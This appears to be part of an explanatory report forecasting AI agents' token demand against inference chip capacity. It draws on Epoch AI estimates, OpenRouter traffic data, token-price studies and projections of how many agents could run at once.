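A token multiplier compares one agent task with one chat, so a forecast of total demand also needs an assumption about how many tasks agents will do. Suppose agents replace a share s of all chats, one task for each chat, and every agent task uses m times as many tokens. The remaining chats use 1 − s of the original tokens and the agents use sm, so total tokens grow by a factor of

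1 + s(m − 1)

| Share of chats replaced | m = 4 | m = 15 | m = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 times | 1.14 times | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 121 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 8 times | 600 times |

If agents replace 10% of chats, the forecast is 50 times higher with the multiplier of 1,200 that Bai and colleagues found for coding agents than with Anthropic's 15. But few chats could turn into a job as large as repairing a software project. Replacing 0.12% of chats with such jobs would add about as many tokens as replacing 10% with agents that use 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Forecasters therefore need separate shares for different kinds of work.

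The formula also leaves out new tasks. People give agents jobs that they would never have tried in a chat, and some agents start work without being asked. If these new jobs equaled 10% of the original number of chats, total growth at m = 15 would be 3.9 times instead of 2.4. Gartner (2026), a business research company, said in March that agentic models need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, and can do many more tasks than a person using a chatbot.

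Spending would grow less than token use. With the cost multiplier of 3.3 from the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 example and a share of 10%, spending would rise by 23% while tokens rose by 140%. Computing demand also depends on model size, because a small model needs less computation per token than a large one.

### How many tokens can the chips serve?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates inference capacity, the supply side of the forecast. The 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, part of the Blackwell generation, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how many tokens these chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

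A server handles a request in two stages. It first processes the input tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values. Computing speed limits this stage, because the chips load the model's parameters from memory once and use them on thousands of tokens. The server then generates the output one token at a time. For every new token, the chips load the parameters again, along with the stored keys and values for the whole context, so memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors) limits this stage.

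Servers make better use of bandwidth by handling many requests in a batch. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, and requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch calculated that loading the parameters takes about 868 milliseconds over the whole output, however many requests share the batch. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds for loading its own keys and values, and about 1.5 milliseconds of computation. The chips can compute and move data at the same time, so a batch of B requests takes whichever is longer:

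868 + 0.5B milliseconds, or 1.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 requests. Beyond that, a larger batch doesn't increase tokens per second. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the limit is only 130 requests.

Real systems fall short of these ideal speeds. Epoch compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and concluded that chips achieved about 65% of their stated computing speed and 30% of their bandwidth. That reduced its estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. The table gives Epoch's estimates for all 3.4 million chips, and the last two columns are calculated from those estimates.

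| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Requests per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 20 million | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 6 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 500,000 | 65 billion |

Output capacity falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest. Most of the fall comes from the longest requests having 16 times as much input. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes mainly from the extra work per token in a longer context. Demand and capacity need to be compared in the same unit. An agent's token multiplier usually includes its input, but the 500 million figure already allows for 128,000 input tokens per request, so comparing total tokens with it would count the input twice.

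Epoch modeled each request as a single turn, with the server processing all the input from scratch, and acknowledged that a fuller account would cover conversations with many turns. Agents get most of their input from the cache, so the 500 million figure probably understates what the chips could do for them. Memory would still set a limit. By Epoch's figures, the keys and values for 128,000 tokens take up about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack could hold fewer than 2,900 such contexts alongside the model.

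### Is demand growing faster than capacity?

Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and demand by a factor of around 10. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow by a factor of 2.9 a year. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts.

The estimate of 10 comes from the number of tokens Google processed and from Exponential View, a technology newsletter, which estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch said the chips in its analysis could serve this traffic if contexts were short or medium. At 128,000 input tokens per request, they could produce only 500 million output tokens a second, a tenth of the 5 billion. But totals like this normally include input. With 128 input tokens for every output token,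 only about 39 million of the 5 billion would be output, and capacity would be 13 times demand. At Epoch's growth rates, demand would take about 2.4 years to catch up.

Epoch's estimate of potential demand from software engineers is much higher. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If the 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as people at these two companies, Epoch estimates that they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper end is eight times the long-context capacity, but to reach it, Epoch treated a spending limit at one of the world's richest companies as typical use.

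Epoch described all its proxies for demand as imperfect. It didn't know how large the models handling the traffic were, how much contexts had lengthened, or how much price changes had increased use. Growth in tokens on small models would require far fewer chips than the same growth on a model like Kimi K2.6. The capacity figures are also idealized, since companies use many of the same chips to train models.

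Caching makes token totals even harder to interpret. Between January and September 2026, the share of agents' tokens on OpenRouter that servers had to process from scratch fell from roughly 40% to roughly 10%. If total tokens grew tenfold during such a fall, the number processed from scratch would grow only 2.5-fold. Output would still grow tenfold if its share of the total stayed the same, and generating output takes most of a model's running time.

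Newer data suggest that capacity for agents has grown faster than Epoch assumed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch analysis by Li from November 2026, compares that growth with a 2.6× increase in computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. The 4.6× figure relies on an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Agents depend heavily on memory, so they benefit more than raw computing speed suggests.

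If capacity grows 4.6 times a year and demand still grows tenfold, demand would still outgrow capacity, but by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. The 13-fold surplus calculated above would then last about 3.3 years instead of 2.4. The 4.6 figure measures one past year, while the 3.4 figure is a trend for a fixed model and context length. The 2.6 figure for growth in computing power is also lower than the 3.4 that Epoch projected in May.

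Demand may have sped up as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Twelve doublings would multiply usage by 4,096, so that pace can't last long. The figure also covers only people with unusually easy access to the models and unusually good reasons to use them.

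### What people use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's data show more directly how much traffic comes from agents. On February 6, 2026, agents used more tokens there than humans for the first time, and in the last week of September they used about 7 times as many. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) gave totals of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans, a ratio of 5.2. In October, agents used 76% of all tokens on OpenRouter, up from 8% a year earlier.

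These ratios compare total traffic, so they depend on the number of tasks as well as the tokens each one uses. If an agent task used 15 times as many tokens as a chat, a ratio of 7 would mean about one agent task for every two chats. If it used 1,200 times as many, the same ratio would mean one agent task for every 171 chats.

OpenRouter infers whether requests come from people or agents. Each month it classifies every API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, as agentic, human or mixed. It looks at tool calls, the number of turns in a key's conversations and how quickly its requests follow one another. A busy customer service chatbot could resemble an agent by some of these signs, because many people's requests would arrive in quick succession through one key. Long conversations also use more tokens, so sorting keys partly by the number of turns pushes heavy users into the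 agentic group.

OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps. Even if Downing's 8.7 trillion tokens were a single day's traffic, OpenRouter would account for only about 2% of Exponential View's worldwide estimate. But the shift toward agents extends beyond OpenRouter. Quilici and colleagues wrote in August that long agentic sessions dominated the traffic of companies that serve models, and that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents had overtaken spending on ChatGPT in April.

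Between January and November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold but spending grew only 7.6-fold, so the average price of a token fell by 83%. Better caching explains part of the drop, since at Sonnet 5 prices it would have roughly halved the average cost of agents' tokens between January and September. The rest presumably came from price cuts, cheaper models and the shift from chat to agents.

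Estimating revenue or chip purchases from OpenRouter's token count would thus have overstated growth almost sixfold. A 7.6-fold increase in ten months is still very fast, equivalent to about 11-fold in a year, though some of it may reflect customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Spending on computing has grown more slowly, by about 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

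### What happens to the price of a completed task?

Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make a task cheaper, because newer models may use more of them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, using benchmark scores to adjust for quality. The price of the same model fell about 10% a year (0.10 log points), while quality-adjusted prices fell about 52% (0.73 log points). But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices declined.

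The quality adjustment depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu excluded those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the main result.

Other researchers have found much faster declines in the cost of a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found a decline by a factor of about 13 a year over three years. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhu's finding on completed tasks, which covers only the period for which Zhu could measure token use. The results may differ partly because buyers don't always choose the cheapest model that could do the job.

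Companies also give better models harder work. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the inference cost of an agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028. It expects each generation of AI to need more tokens, and often more expensive ones. If the cost per token halved over that period, a fivefold increase would require ten times as many tokens per workflow. Gartner doesn't show its calculation in the announcement. The workflows of 2028 will probably do more than today's, so the forecast doesn't mean the same task will cost five times as much.

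Gartner also says that a task given to an agentic reasoning model costs the provider at least 5 times as much as a basic chatbot interaction. This is a cost multiplier, so it shouldn't replace m in the token formula.

### How many agents could run at once?

Forecasters can also skip chat and estimate how many agents the chip supply could support. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of GPUs, then used that number to estimate the number of agents.

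The result was 30 to 170 million agents running at once on today's most capable models. Working around the clock, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The number depends heavily on the model. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least 30 times as many on the same hardware.

Epoch's May estimate allows a rough check. If the long-context capacity it gives, 500 million output tokens per second, grew 3.4 times a year for two years, it would reach about 5.8 billion by the end of 2027. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed Epoch assumed for each user, that would support about 165 million agents. This matches the top of Li and Bye's range, but partly by luck, since the two calculations use different models and sets of chips. Agents also generate no tokens while waiting for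 a tool, though their context may still take up memory.

These are estimates of supply, and hours of running time are a poor guide to how much useful work agents would do. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centers could limit the available hardware. Demand for that many agents will depend on how good they are and how much they cost.

### Shortage or efficiency?

The case for a shortage is strongest for large models with long contexts. Agents on those models need a lot of fast memory, which is already hard to get. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. By May, Anthropic had reduced quotas at peak hours, which Epoch AI took as a sign of strain.

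Efficiency gains could offset much of the growth in tokens. If the cost of a given result really falls 13-fold in a year, ten times as many results of the same quality would cost less in total than before. But part of that fall comes from better chips, which the capacity estimates already include, so a forecaster who applies the full 13-fold fall would count those chips twice. Cheaper results also encourage people to use agents more, and many users will switch to a better model instead of paying less for the old one.

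Both could happen at once. Epoch expects that, in a shortage, tokens from the largest models would become more expensive, companies would reserve those models for their most valuable work, and everyday users would move to smaller ones that soon match today's best. The 83% fall in OpenRouter's average price shows no general rise in token prices through November 2026. But there could still be a shortage of tokens from the largest models that doesn't show up in the average, because a move toward small models would lower it even while the largest models became more expensive.
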